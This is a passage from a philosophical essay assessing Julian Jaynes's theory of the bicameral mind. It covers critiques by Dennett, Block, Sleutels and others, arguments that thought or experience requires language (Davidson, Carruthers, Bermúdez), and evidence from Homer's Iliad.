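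Dennett is happy to discard much of the rest. He calls the theory about the two hemispheres Jaynes's "largest and most dispensable optional module", and the part he would most like to discard is the hallucinations. He also treats two of Jaynes's other ideas as optional. One is the suggestion that conscious communities killed children who stayed bicameral. The other is the explanation that the Greeks put the mind in the chest because hard decisions make people breathe faster. Dennett also thinks other factors could replace any of the seven that Jaynes lists behind the change.

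The remaining claim is that at some time after language began, people acquired concepts that reorganised their minds. Dennett says of Jaynes that "something like what he proposes has to be right". But Jaynes's late date depends on the voices. Without them, the theory would fit a revolution 50,000 years ago as well as one in the Bronze Age, or many small changes instead of a revolution.

### False or banal

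Block returned to the dispute in the 1990s, when Dennett was himself arguing that culture constructs human consciousness. In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block goes through the senses of "conscious" one at a time and challenges Dennett to find one in which this claim is both true and interesting.

Block thinks the claim is plainly false for phenomenal consciousness. It would mean that people biologically like us once ate, drank and had sex without there being anything it was like for them. He asks whether anyone would seriously wonder if Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, first experienced eating or smelling at seven, when she began to learn language. Children acquire their culture by seeing and hearing, so they cannot need that culture to see and hear. Block grants that culture *affects* experience. If a lost Bach cantata opened with the same seven notes as "Rudolph the Red-Nosed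 Reindeer", an example he borrows from Dennett, we could not hear it as Bach's congregation did. But culture can affect something without creating it, as it does with feet, which differ between people who go barefoot in the Himalayas and people who wear high heels every day.

Block gives much the same answer for access consciousness. Dogs use what they perceive to guide what they do, and he sees no reason why thought or perception would have evolved if nothing could use their contents. Newborns might lack access consciousness, but it could still be biological, just as teeth are biological even though babies are usually born without them.

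The next case is the thought that one is in a certain mental state. Block doubts that there was ever a time when no child could say "Carry me, my leg hurts", which he takes to express such a thought. This is a good objection to dating the origin of such thoughts to 1000 BC, but it doesn't show whether they need language, because the child in the example can talk.

Block distinguishes two kinds of self-consciousness. One is a minimal ability to think about oneself, which he believes chimpanzees have. The other is the ability to think of oneself under some sophisticated description, as when the head of a university department thinks of herself as the person who chairs it and keeps the keys. She needs a culture for that because she needs the concept of a department chair. Block concludes that culture does construct self-consciousness in this second sense, but he calls the claim "utterly banal".

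Dennett replied in 1995 that Block was begging the question. Dennett does not accept that phenomenal and access consciousness differ in kind. He thinks conscious states differ only in how rich their contents are and how much they influence the rest of the mind. Block answered that a difference of degree does not meet his challenge, because Dennett still has to say which degree of richness or influence culture constructs. Rich colour vision is a poor candidate, since the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that the Dani of New Guinea, who have two colour words, learned new words more easily for the clearest examples of a colour, such as a typical blue, than for in-between shades.

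Block is right to demand an answer, but he leaves out the best one Jaynes could give. Jaynes could point to a person who lies awake after an argument, replaying the afternoon and imagining tomorrow's apology. This case falls between a child saying that her leg hurts and a woman thinking of herself as a department chair. It isn't obvious that people could always do this, and the claim that they learned to do it by talking isn't banal. Thinking of oneself as a department chair requires the concept of one, but Jaynes would need an argument to show that reliving an afternoon requires mental vocabulary.

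Jaynes's followers complain that critics attack a sense of "consciousness" he never intended. The Julian Jaynes Society's *Consciousness Is the Word Preventing People from Understanding Jaynesian Psychology* (2022) advises readers to start from his definitions. That advice is fair, but Jaynes contributed to the confusion. Block reports that, according to the philosopher W. V. Quine, Quine asked Jaynes what it was like to be a person before consciousness was invented, and Jaynes replied that it was no different from being a table or a chair. If Quine remembered correctly, Jaynes was at least sometimes making the claim about experience that Block found ridiculous.

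### Greek zombies

The claim about experience may be hard to believe without being impossible. In *Greek Zombies*, Jan Sleutels (2006) notes how often Block uses words like "ridiculous", "ludicrous" and "obvious" where one would expect an argument. Sleutels shares Block's intuitions but doesn't trust them. He argues only that, given what we know, people in recent history could have had minds fundamentally different from ours, not that Jaynes was right about history. In philosophy a "zombie" is usually a creature that behaves like us but experiences nothing. Sleutels uses the word more loosely and allows that his Greek zombies may have had experiences, although he doubts that anyone could establish whether they did.

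Sleutels first supposes that consciousness is a cultural construction, like baseball, so Jaynes has to show that the early Greeks lacked the concept. The absence of a word for it is weak evidence, since the relevant texts may be lost or people may have had the concept without writing about it. Sleutels thinks Jaynes has a better argument, which is that the Greeks described their minds in a way that left no room for the concept, with gods and outside forces moving them to act.

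This leads to a difficulty that Block had not raised. The Greeks needed a set of connected concepts to have a rival conception of the mind. Sleutels argues that, on a strict view of concepts, nobody can have them without a mental workspace in which to reason with them, and he thinks this workspace is much the same as access consciousness or Jaynes's mind-space. On this view, evidence that the Greeks had a different conception of the mind would also be evidence that they were conscious. If they were not conscious, they would have had no concepts at all, which is hard to believe of people who composed the *Iliad*.

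Like Jaynes and Dennett, Sleutels avoids the difficulty by allowing that concepts can exist without consciousness. He distinguishes A-concepts, which a person can use freely in reasoning, from B-concepts (for "bicameral"), which only sort things by the response they call for. Someone with the A-concept of a cow can infer that a cow is an animal and gives milk. Someone with only the B-concept can't draw such inferences, and applies "cow" to whatever sets off the same response, perhaps including pictures and stone figures of cows.

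It is hard to see how people with only B-concepts could have run Babylon. A judge who applied a general law about oxen to a neighbour's ox had to connect the animal with its owner, the damage and the payment due. But Jaynes can avoid this difficulty because he doesn't need B-concepts. The difficulty arises because Sleutels roughly equates mind-space with access consciousness, whereas Jaynes thinks people can reason and judge without any mind-space. If the Greeks had access consciousness and lacked only introspective consciousness, they could have reasoned about oxen and gods with ordinary concepts without reflecting on their own thinking.

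Sleutels then supposes the opposite, that consciousness is a natural kind, something that belongs to nature however people classify it, as gold does. He considers two philosophical views of such kinds. Idealists hold that our concepts help make up the world as we experience it, and that in a sense even gravity did not exist for people who lacked the concept. Idealism does not automatically help Jaynes, because Kant, the best-known idealist, thought that any thinker must be able to add "I think" to each of her thoughts. Sleutels answers that Kant was describing the kind of mind that Newton's physics and Euclid's geometry require, and that the Mycenaean Greeks were not doing anything like either.

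Realists, including Block, hold that natural kinds do not depend on our concepts. Sleutels replies that even if we can't be wrong about our own consciousness now, we can't infer from this when it began. Biological kinds also have histories, and culture has shaped some of these kinds. Influenza and plague are natural, but sanitation, diet, medicine and travel have influenced the evolution of the microbes that cause them. He suggests that culture may shape a developing brain in a similar way, and sees no obvious way to rule out that consciousness is "like a disease" in this respect.

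The comparison shows that something can be biological and still depend on culture, which Block seems to assume is impossible. However, plague killed people who had no concept of plague, so the comparison does not show that consciousness could depend on a concept *of consciousness*. It also does not show that culture created consciousness rather than altered it. Sleutels makes a good case that Block has not proved Jaynes's claim absurd, but that does not mean there is much evidence for the claim.

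### Pain, perception and the story of a life

Pain is much more like gravity than money, since a toddler's banged knee hurts before she has the concept of pain. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, a former student of Jaynes, made this argument in *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices*, his address to a 2008 conference held in Jaynes's honour. He says that Jaynes would never have kicked a dog, even though his theory implies that dogs are unconscious. Harnad holds that being conscious means being able to feel, and that all mammals can feel. In *First Person Singular* (2009), he asks whether he was a zombie, unable to feel anything, until he learned the word "mind".

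A concept can still change pain, since someone who thinks the ache in her chest is a heart attack will probably suffer more than someone who thinks it is indigestion. Block (1999), in *Ridiculing social constructivism about phenomenal consciousness*, classes this as causal influence. Culture can influence who gets leukaemia, but leukaemia, unlike money, is not made of customs and beliefs.

Perceptual access, like gravity, also seems not to depend on anyone having a concept of it. The toddler guards her knee without any concept of access or of guarding. Jaynes accepts that she can do this but refuses to call it consciousness. He recalls a philosopher at a meeting who protested that he was perceiving Jaynes at that moment, and so was surely conscious of him. Jaynes thought the man was conscious only of the argument he was making, and could have been more conscious of Jaynes with his eyes shut.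 If so, they disagreed about what the word "conscious" means.

Gary Williams (2011), in *What is it like to be nonconscious?*, defends Jaynes by openly drawing that line. He grants that there is something it is like for an animal to engage with its surroundings, but reserves "consciousness" for the silent inner monologue of an adult who has language, which he says children learn through metaphor and storytelling. This is the most plausible version of the theory, and it no longer includes the claim that Block found ridiculous. Williams also hopes to deflate the "hard problem" of why physical processes give rise to experience at all. It's hard to see how, because if the animals he calls nonconscious have experiences, those experiences still need explaining.

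In *Consciousness Behind Closed Doors* (2013), Williams contrasts "thick" views, on which we are conscious throughout our waking lives, with "thin" views like Jaynes's, on which consciousness comes and goes. A thin view makes bicameral people easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that they existed.

Of the three, only self-narration has much in common with money or baseball. The inner space behind the eyes exists only because people imagine it, and a person cannot think of her life as a pilgrimage or a career without those concepts. But she does not need the concept of *consciousness*. The philosopher P. M. S. Hacker points out in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness* that the ancients had no such term, although they did ask how we know our own perceptions and thoughts. If being conscious required our concept of consciousness, Solon could not have been conscious, and Jaynes thinks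 he was. Jaynes's theory requires something simpler, such as the habit of saying "I see it" about a solution.

Learning to read may be a better comparison than gravity or money. Nobody could read before people invented writing, and each child has to be taught, but a child can learn without any theory of what reading is. Introspection might be a skill like this, or it might be more like remembering a face, which people can do without words, though words help them describe it. We can't tell which from Dennett's examples, because they show only that some things depend on concepts.

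## Philosophical arguments that thought or experience requires language

Some arguments for the prerequisite claim are philosophical and do not depend on the history of Greece or Babylon. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language cannot think. Others have argued that such a creature cannot feel, or that it has no self.

### Davidson on belief

Davidson argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982) that a creature must have a language before it can have any thoughts. By "thoughts" he means propositional attitudes, such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. He does not hold that each thought needs a sentence to express it. He accepts that animals without language can tell colours and tastes apart and can learn. Even if he is right, then, a dog might still feel pain, and he sees no reason to be less kind to it. His conclusion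 matters more for access consciousness as Block defines it, because a creature with no beliefs has no premises to reason from.

Davidson begins with an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog misses this and barks up at the oak. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe one of these things and not the other, but nothing the dog does seems to show which one it believes. Davidson doubts that the dog can even believe that the oak is a tree, since it would then need many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water.

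This may show only that English sentences are a poor way to describe what a dog believes. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, points out that even if thoughts and sentences both draw fine distinctions, it does not follow that only a creature with sentences can draw them. Davidson himself concedes that the example suggests only that there can't be *much* thought without language. His main argument, in a form close to the one Roskies gives it, is:

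1. A creature that has any thoughts has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of a belief has language.
4. Therefore, a creature that has any thoughts has language.

The first step is fairly safe, since nobody can fear that the cat has escaped without believing something about the cat. Davidson supports the second with an example. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. A loud noise could startle him without his believing anything, but to be surprised about the coin he has to notice that his belief was false, which requires a belief about a belief. Davidson thinks that any creature with enough beliefs to count as thinking must be open to such surprises.

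But a creature can change its mind without noticing that it has done so. A dog that expects food in its bowl, finds the bowl empty and starts to search has changed its view of the bowl, but it need not also think that its earlier view was false. Roskies adds that a creature seems to need beliefs before it can have beliefs about them. In *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, a commentary on her paper, Ulrike Pompe-Alama suggests that the concept of a belief may matter for justifying one's actions but not for having beliefs.

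Davidson could answer that the dog is not really surprised. Roskies replies by citing experiments in which five-month-old infants look longer when a screen drops to reveal one toy where there should be two, and monkeys react to similar mismatches. If this is surprise, then surprise does not require language, and by Davidson's own test neither does the concept of a belief. If it is too primitive to count, Davidson needs some other reason to think that every believer can be surprised in the more demanding way. This is difficult because children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", yet many psychologists think they don't fully understand what a belief is until about four. Roskies concludes that the argument seems convincing because "the concept of a belief" means something modest in the second step and something much more demanding in the third.

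For Davidson, having the concept of a belief means understanding that a belief can be false. He thinks people get this idea by interpreting each other's speech, and he compares it to judging distance. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of a far-off object but not its distance. If she could move, she could work out the distance by looking from a second place. Davidson calls the equivalent process between two speakers *triangulation*. Each reacts to the same object and to the other's words about it, and so comes to think of the object as something either of them could be wrong about.

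Davidson admits that he does not know how to show that this is the only way to get the concept. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, quotes a similar admission from the 1975 essay, where he calls his case "not an argument, but a proposal". Roskies sees no reason why two creatures could not triangulate by doing things together without speaking. One creature might even manage alone, since it has more than one sense. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. Davidson would say that an animal could learn to trust touch over sight without grasping that sight had misled it. This is a fair reply, but he gives no reason to think that talking is the only remedy. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that Davidson shows at most that a thinker must be *capable* of triangulating, and that a creature that has always lived alone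 might have that ability.

Davidson also discusses an imaginary creature of this kind, Donald Weiss's Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and never meets anyone. One day Arthur heats a strange piece of metal and cannot hammer it into shape. He tries again, paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson complains that Weiss's description assumes Arthur has beliefs, but agrees that Arthur has reflective thoughts if he is surprised. It is hard to see why Arthur's behaviour should be weaker evidence of thought because he has nobody to talk to.

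In *Rational Animals*, Davidson claims that a creature without language cannot have a thought. Couto reads him as a sceptic who makes only the weaker claim, which is easier to defend, that we could never confirm that such a creature thinks. Davidson compares people who explain animals' behaviour by attributing beliefs to them to an observer who supposes that a heat-seeking missile wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may have no better explanation and still be wrong. But we can explain the missile's behaviour better by saying that its builders wanted to destroy aeroplanes, while Davidson concedes that we often have no better explanation of a dog's behaviour than one that attributes beliefs to it.

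### From thoughts about experiences to experience

Higher-order thought theory poses a more direct threat to the dog's pain. According to the American philosopher David Rosenthal, who has defended it since the 1980s, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in that state. On other versions, she only has to be able to have one readily. The theory does not mention language, so anyone who wants to derive a language requirement from it has to add a premise:

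1. An experience is conscious only if its owner can think about having it.
2. Only a creature with language can think about having an experience.
3. Therefore, only a creature with language has conscious experiences.

Carruthers (1989) defended something close to the first premise in *Brute Experience*. He describes a driver who steers around a double-parked lorry while thinking about next summer's holiday. A moment later, the driver has no idea what he has been doing or seeing. Carruthers argues that the driver must have seen the lorry, or he would have hit it, but that seeing it did not feel like anything. He gives blindsight as another example, since some patients can catch a ball thrown from their blind side. If people can act on experiences that feel like nothing, a dog's skill at avoiding lorries does not show that it sees consciously.

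Many philosophers held that a state is conscious if it causes a belief in its own existence. Carruthers thought this could not be enough, because that belief might itself be unconscious. For example, someone might suddenly notice that she has long been calling the members of a philosophical school "we" and getting angry when others criticise them. She already believed that she shared their views, but not consciously. Carruthers proposed instead that an experience is conscious if its owner can think about it consciously, and that a thought is conscious if its owner can think about that thought. He assumed that dogs, cats, sheep, cattle, pigs and chickens have no such thoughts, and concluded that none of their experiences, including pain, are conscious.

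Language comes into this account only "at one remove". Carruthers believed that conscious thought depends on language, at least as a matter of fact, but he did not argue for this in the paper, and his conclusion about animals did not depend on it.

The driver is a poor model for a dog. He misses the lorry because he is thinking about his holiday, while a dog chasing a ball may be attending only to the ball. He may also have experienced the lorry and then forgotten it, as with the drill in Block's example. Blindsight is better evidence, because the patients deny seeing anything at the time. But they usually need to be asked to guess before they use information from the blind area, whereas a dog uses what it sees without prompting.

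The American philosopher Fred Dretske argued against the first premise in a 1993 paper, *Conscious Experience*. Suppose someone looks at two large groups of spots, one after the other, and the only difference is that the second has one spot fewer. She sees every spot in both groups but does not notice the difference. Her two experiences differ, since only one includes the extra spot, yet she has no thought about that difference. Dretske concluded that a state is conscious because it makes its owner conscious *of something*, such as a spot, and that she need not be conscious of the state itself. On this view, a dog can be conscious of a ball without being aware that it is seeing one.

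Higher-order theorists can reply that a blindsight patient also has a state that registers the X in front of him, but that this state is not conscious. Dretske then has to explain how it differs from ordinary sight without appealing to the patient's awareness of seeing. He could say that people can use what they ordinarily see far more freely than a patient can use what he registers through blindsight. Dretske's objection gives a good reason to doubt that every conscious experience needs a thought about it, but it does not by itself explain unconscious perception.

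Someone who accepts the first premise can still reject the second. Rosenthal thinks the required thoughts use only very simple concepts and that creatures without language may have them. William Lycan, another American philosopher, replaces the thoughts with a kind of inner perception, in which the brain monitors some of its own states. This needn't involve concepts. Even if Davidson's argument works, it does not establish the second premise, because it concerns the concept of a belief. A creature could perhaps think of a pain as a pain without grasping that beliefs can be false.

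### How Carruthers changed his mind

Carruthers soon gave up parts of his 1989 position. In *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), he no longer held that a pain has to be conscious to deserve sympathy. He still denied that most animals have conscious mental states, but now because he thought some version of higher-order thought theory best explained such states. He wrote that researchers disagreed about whether apes can think about their own mental states but generally agreed that cats, dogs, sheep and pigs cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his arguments from this period as making phenomenal consciousness depend on "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states. On this view, animals and infants lack consciousness because they lack certain concepts, whether or not those concepts come from language.

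According to the *Philosophical Review*'s 2021 review of *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers had concluded by 2015 that there is no such thing as conscious thought. If that is right, not even an adult's experience could meet his 1989 definition.

*Human and Animal Minds* (2019) replaces higher-order theory with *global workspace theory*, on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once. According to Simon's review of the book, Carruthers now holds that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are phenomenally conscious, even though many of them could have brains that do something similar. He adds that this makes no moral difference, because he does not think consciousness is what matters morally.

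Carruthers summarises the reasoning in a blog post, *The Positive Semantic Argument*. Someone who wonders whether a monkey is phenomenally conscious is asking whether its mind contains anything like *this*, where "this" picks out one of her own experiences. He compares her to someone moving to a new city who visits a neighbourhood and says that this is the sort of place to live. She may not be able to say what she likes about it. Whether a second neighbourhood is of the same sort depends on what someone with her tastes would say after visiting it. Similarly, the monkey has a state like *this* if the questioner's tendency to make such judgements, placed in the monkey's mind, would produce the same verdict. But a monkey that could make such judgements could reflect on its own experiences, and its mind would no longer be a monkey's. Carruthers concludes that the question has no answer for monkeys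 or for infants.

One could object that a test can fail even when there is a fact to find. A hot thermometer put into a thimbleful of cold water warms the water and gives the wrong reading, but the water still had a temperature beforehand. Carruthers would answer that temperature is a real property, but that once we know how a mind works, there is no further property for the word "this" to refer to. The argument therefore depends on this denial, which many people who worry about animal pain would reject.

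*Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* makes two objections to Carruthers that a supporter of global workspace theory could accept. First, he holds that science cannot revise our ordinary idea that consciousness does not come in degrees, but he expects us to give up our ordinary idea that there is always a fact about who is conscious. Second, scientists may yet link consciousness to a core broadcasting mechanism, and it could be a definite fact that an animal has this mechanism even if its mind is otherwise unlike ours.

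### No language, no self

The British psychologist Euan Macphail came closer than any of these philosophers to a prerequisite claim about experience. In *The Evolution of Consciousness* (1998), he argued roughly as follows:

1. Nothing can feel pain or pleasure unless there is a self to feel it.
2. A self develops only through language.
3. Therefore, animals and infants without language feel neither pain nor pleasure.

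Macphail thought that animals learn by associating one thing with another, and that association alone does not let them represent anything as being *about* something else. A speaker can do this because in a sentence she picks out a subject and says something about it, and so she can represent things as being about herself. He also pointed out that adults remember almost nothing from their first few years, as one might expect if there had been no self then to have the experiences.

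The word "self" has to mean the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true. If a self is just whoever has the pain, the first premise is trivial, but a baby could have a self without language. If it is an idea of oneself, the second premise is more plausible, but we have no reason to think that pain requires such an idea. The missing memories do not add much support either. People under some sedatives complain of pain during a medical procedure and remember nothing afterwards. Adults have also forgotten most of what happened when they were two and a half, even though they could already talk.

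Dennett's account in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) can sound similar, but he denies something different to creatures without language. He holds that many processes in the brain interpret the world at the same time, and that no single place brings their results together for an inner observer. He thinks people seem to have one orderly stream of thoughts because they acquire a kind of program, mostly from their culture, that makes the brain work through things one at a time. He imagines an early speaker who asks for help when nobody is around, hears his own question and answers it, so that his voice passes information from one part of his brain to another. Later, he suggests, people learned to do this silently. He describes the self as the central character in the story people tell about themselves.

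On Dennett's account, a dog lacks the verbal stream and the self that goes with it. He does not say that the dog also lacks phenomenal consciousness, because he doesn't accept that there is any such thing beyond what brains do with information. He allows that animals discriminate, want and avoid things, and that they can suffer to different degrees. The story of the early speaker makes it plausible that talking to oneself is useful, but it does not show that only words could provide the same benefit. If an ape's brain already has good connections between the relevant parts, or if the ape can picture the next step of a plan, it may have an orderly stream of thought without words.

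In *Anxious* (2015), LeDoux argues that the brain circuits that make a rat freeze at the sight of a threat do not produce the feeling of fear in people. People can sweat in response to threatening pictures they do not consciously see, yet report no fear. He thinks a person feels fear only if she is aware that she herself is in danger, and that she interprets the situation using what she knows about fear and about herself.

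In *The Deep History of Ourselves* (2019) and *The Four Realms of Existence* (2023), LeDoux applies Tulving's three kinds of awareness to animals. He suspects that only humans are aware of themselves as existing through time, and he attributes this partly to language. He allows that some other mammals may be aware of facts, and that tacit awareness of the present may be more widespread. He therefore denies creatures without language something close to introspective consciousness, along with emotions as adult humans have them. His case is weakest where he moves from introspective consciousness to emotion. A rat could be aware that something threatens its body without any idea of its past or future, and that might be enough for a simple kind of fear.

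### Bermúdez on thinking without words

Sleutels recounts that Davidson once wrote that he was thankful not to be a developmental psychologist, because we have no good vocabulary for describing "half-formed minds". The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez tried to provide one in *Thinking without Words* (2003). He argues that infants and animals have beliefs and desires, which we can identify by working out what would make their actions succeed. He also thinks they can reason in simple ways. For example, an animal that treats "absent" as the opposite of "present" can rule something out without having a general concept of "not".

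Bermúdez thinks this kind of thinking has a limit, however. A creature without language can think about a lion or a waterhole but not about its own thoughts or anyone else's. His argument is:

1. To think about a thought, someone must hold it in mind in a form that shows its structure, so that she can see what follows from it and what supports it.
2. Images and maps do not show this structure, but sentences do.
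3. If the brain also has sentences in a code of its own, they are not accessible to consciousness, so nobody can hold them in mind.
4. Therefore, only someone who has a public language can think about thoughts.

The third step answers an objection that works against Davidson. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that thinking takes place in an inner "language of thought", and Roskies notes that if animals have one, they can have beliefs without speaking a language. Bermúdez can accept this, because he denies only that such a code would let an animal examine its beliefs.

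Even if Bermúdez and the higher-order theorists are both right, their views don't rule out conscious pain in animals. A pain has no premises or conclusions, so someone can notice that her knee hurts without seeing what the pain implies. Bermúdez's first step therefore gives no reason to think that she needs a sentence to notice it.

Robert Lurz made the main objection in a 2007 paper, which Roskies cites as evidence that the limit is in dispute. To think about what someone else believes, a creature may only need to represent the situation as the other takes it to be, without inspecting the structure of the other's thought. For example, a chimpanzee might represent a rival's belief that the food is behind the left-hand rock by picturing the food there. The last step is also open to doubt. Roskies mentions the philosopher Andy Clark's suggestion that symbols can turn our own thoughts into objects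 that we can think about. If so, a creature might need a few symbols for this but not a whole language.

Bermúdez's first step is most plausible for people who are checking their reasons. The woman who lay awake after an argument may have asked herself whether jealousy really explained what she said that afternoon. She would have had to compare that explanation with another and consider what supported each, which is hard to imagine doing in pictures. But his argument gives no reason to think that she needed sentences to replay the afternoon or picture the apology.

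## The evidence of ancient texts

Bermúdez thinks that people need sentences to examine their own reasons. Jaynes goes further, claiming that whole peoples once had sentences but never examined their reasons. He looks for such peoples in the oldest surviving literature, starting with the *Iliad*, the Greek epic about a quarrel between the warrior Achilles and his commander Agamemnon during the siege of Troy. Texts in Egyptian hieroglyphs and Mesopotamian cuneiform are much older, but he considers their psychological vocabulary very hard to translate.

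He argues that the people who composed the oldest parts of the poem could not introspect, because the words later Greeks used for the mind originally referred to bodily or physical things, and because the characters obey gods instead of making decisions. Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, since, as Block argued, people may think much as we do but have a different theory of thought. Both premises are also only partly true.

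### Four Greek words

Homer had no single word for the mind. Dedović (2021), in *'Minds' in 'Homer'*, surveys the words that did some of its work. These four matter most for Jaynes:

| Word | Physical use in the *Iliad* | Mental use in the *Iliad* |
|---|---|---|
| *Thumos*, perhaps from a root meaning "smoke" or "motion" | Leaves a dying man's limbs for the underworld | Odysseus argues with it about whether to run away |
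| *Phrenes*, the midriff or lungs | Surround the heart at the place where a spear strikes | Grief enters them, and a liar hides his thoughts in them |
| *Noos*, perhaps from a verb meaning "to see" | No definite place in the body | A person can hide a thought in it |
| *Psyche*, the life or ghost | Escapes through a wound | None |

Jaynes thinks such words went through four phases. At first a word referred to something an onlooker could see, such as violent movement. It then came to mean a sensation inside the body, such as a pounding heart. Later, speakers treated the organ as a container for thoughts and feelings, and finally these containers merged into one conscious self. On this account, *thumos* first meant visible agitation and only later meant part of a mind.

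That order is plausible. When exhausted fawns have no strength left in their *phrenes*, the poet seems to mean that they are out of breath. Grief also makes people catch their breath, so it would be natural to say that grief had entered the *phrenes*. But the physical and mental uses occur side by side in the *Iliad*, so the poem doesn't show one turning into the other. In the first book, Achilles is crying on the beach, and his mother, the goddess Thetis, asks him not to hide his trouble in his *noos*, so that they can both know it. In book 16, Achilles says the same line to his friend Patroclus, who is crying. Both speakers assume that people can have thoughts that nobody else knows about.

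The physical origin of the words doesn't help Jaynes much either, because on his own theory every word for a mental event first described something physical. English speakers still say that their hearts sank. The introduction to McVeigh's recent article also cites the rarity of the Greek word for "I" in the *Iliad* as evidence, but Greek writers of every period could leave the pronoun out because verb endings show who is acting.

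### Agamemnon's excuse

Early in the poem, Agamemnon takes Briseis, a captive woman whom the army had awarded to Achilles. Achilles stops fighting, and many Greeks die as a result. When the two men make peace in book 19, Agamemnon says that he is not to blame, because Zeus, Fate and a Fury put *atē*, a kind of blindness or madness, into his *phrenes* that day. He asks what he could have done. Jaynes takes this explanation literally. He points out that Achilles accepts it, which would be odd if it were only an excuse.

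The rest of the poem does not fit that reading well. No god speaks to Agamemnon when he decides to take Briseis, and he says he is doing it to show Achilles who is more powerful. In book 9, when he first offers to make amends, he says that he gave in to his own wretched *phrenes*. In book 19, in front of the whole army, he blames Zeus and Fate, but even then he says that he took the woman himself, and he offers compensation. *Atē* is also closer to a modern speaker's "I don't know what came over me" than to a voice giving an order.

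The classicist E. R. Dodds opened *The Greeks and the Irrational* (1951) with this speech. He thought Agamemnon was sincere, because Homer's people attributed to the gods any of their actions that they could not recognise as their own. But Dodds also noticed that they often gave two explanations for the same act, a god and a human motive. If the divine explanation does not replace the human one, Agamemnon can consistently blame Zeus and still compensate Achilles.

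A better scene for Jaynes comes during the original quarrel. Achilles is wondering whether to draw his sword and kill Agamemnon when the goddess Athena, whom nobody else can see, pulls his hair and tells him to stop. This looks much like a hallucination brought on by the stress of a decision. But Achilles is already weighing his options when she arrives. Jaynes says that people in the poem obey such voices "always and immediately", yet Athena tells Achilles that she has come to restrain him "if you will obey". He does obey, but he also gives a reason, which is that the gods listen to those who obey them.

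### Heroes who argue with themselves

In book 11, the other Greeks run away and leave Odysseus alone among the Trojans. He tells his *thumos* that it would be bad to run, but worse to be caught alone. Then he asks why his *thumos* is debating this with him, since he knows that cowards walk away and good fighters stand their ground. No god appears, and he is still thinking it over when the Trojans surround him and he fights.

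Odysseus considers what his *thumos* suggests and rejects it, which Jaynes thinks bicameral people could not do. Jaynes could say that the *thumos* still behaves rather like a voice here, because Odysseus talks as if the idea of running had come from someone else. Dedović cites the classicist Hayden Pelliccia's count of seven speeches in the *Iliad* in which a human being addresses his own *thumos*, four of them about a choice. Pelliccia holds that the *thumos* never answers, although other scholars disagree.

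The Trojan hero Hector makes one of these speeches in book 22, while he waits outside the city walls for Achilles. He remembers a comrade advising him the night before to bring the army inside, and admits he should have listened. He imagines some lesser man saying that Hector trusted his own strength and destroyed his people. He wonders whether to put down his weapons and offer to give back Helen, over whom the war began, but then pictures Achilles killing him unarmed. In a single speech, Hector deliberates, reminisces and narrates his own actions. Jaynes says of the oldest parts of the poem that "No one is even reminiscing".

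Still, the two Homeric epics do differ. Dedović reports Joseph Russo's count of formal scenes in which a character ponders two alternatives. Gods settle five of the seven in the *Iliad* but only one of the eight in the *Odyssey*, the story of Odysseus's voyage home. This fits Jaynes's view that the gods gradually withdrew. However, there are only fifteen scenes, and in all of them a character ponders before anything settles the matter.

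### Snell and Bernard Williams

Before Jaynes, the German classicist Bruno Snell argued in *The Discovery of the Mind* (1946) that Homer's people did not think of themselves as unified persons. He noted that they had several words for parts of the mind but none for the whole, and that their word for the body, *sōma*, meant a corpse. He also thought they did not see themselves as the source of their own decisions. Jaynes agrees with much of this and adds that they heard voices and could not introspect. Neither addition follows from Snell's evidence, which concerns how people understood themselves.

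In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), the English philosopher Bernard Williams replied to Snell that Homer's characters are whole persons, whatever their vocabulary. When Priam begs for the return of Hector's corpse, he is mourning one man and not a collection of parts. Homer's characters also deliberate and decide, often without help from a god. At the start of book 2, Zeus himself lies awake wondering how to honour Achilles, and chooses the plan that seems best to him. No other god tells Zeus what to do, so the poet must have had the idea of someone making up his own mind.

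Williams adds that when gods intervene, they usually give people a reason to act rather than control them directly. He thinks Snell was looking for a concept of the will as a special part of the mind that makes moral choices. Later philosophers developed this concept, and Williams does not think people need it to make decisions.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that Homer's people do not make decisions. It is less damaging to Jaynes's claim about consciousness, because he thinks that people can judge and solve problems unconsciously. Zeus might choose a plan unconsciously, as Marbe's observers chose the heavier weight. Hector is harder to explain this way. He describes a surrender that never happens and how it would end, and it is hard to see how he could do that without imagining it.

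### The problem of later additions

Jaynes admits that the *Iliad* contains many exceptions. He thinks that a long succession of bards composed it orally, that someone wrote it down around 800 BC, and that people went on adding lines for centuries. The exceptions he names include a long speech by the old king Nestor in book 11 and Achilles's reply to Odysseus in book 9, where Achilles says he hates a man who hides one thing in his *phrenes* and says another.

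Classicists agree that the poem contains older and newer material, so this answer is not simply an evasion. But it would make the theory untestable if Jaynes's defenders treated introspection itself as the sign that a line is late. They could instead ask a specialist to sort passages by grammar and by the objects mentioned, such as types of armour, without considering what the passages imply about the mind. If the introspective lines turned out to be late, that would support Jaynes. Dedović suggests comparing the mental language of each book to tell early material from late, and cites statistical work that identifies books 23 and 24 as probable additions.

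The heroes' debates look more like part of the tradition than like later insertions, because four speeches are built around the same stock line. Odysseus asks why his *thumos* is debating with him, and the same question recurs word for word in the speeches of Menelaus, Agenor and Hector. Oral poets relied on such lines, which they learned from older poets, though a stock line need not be very old.

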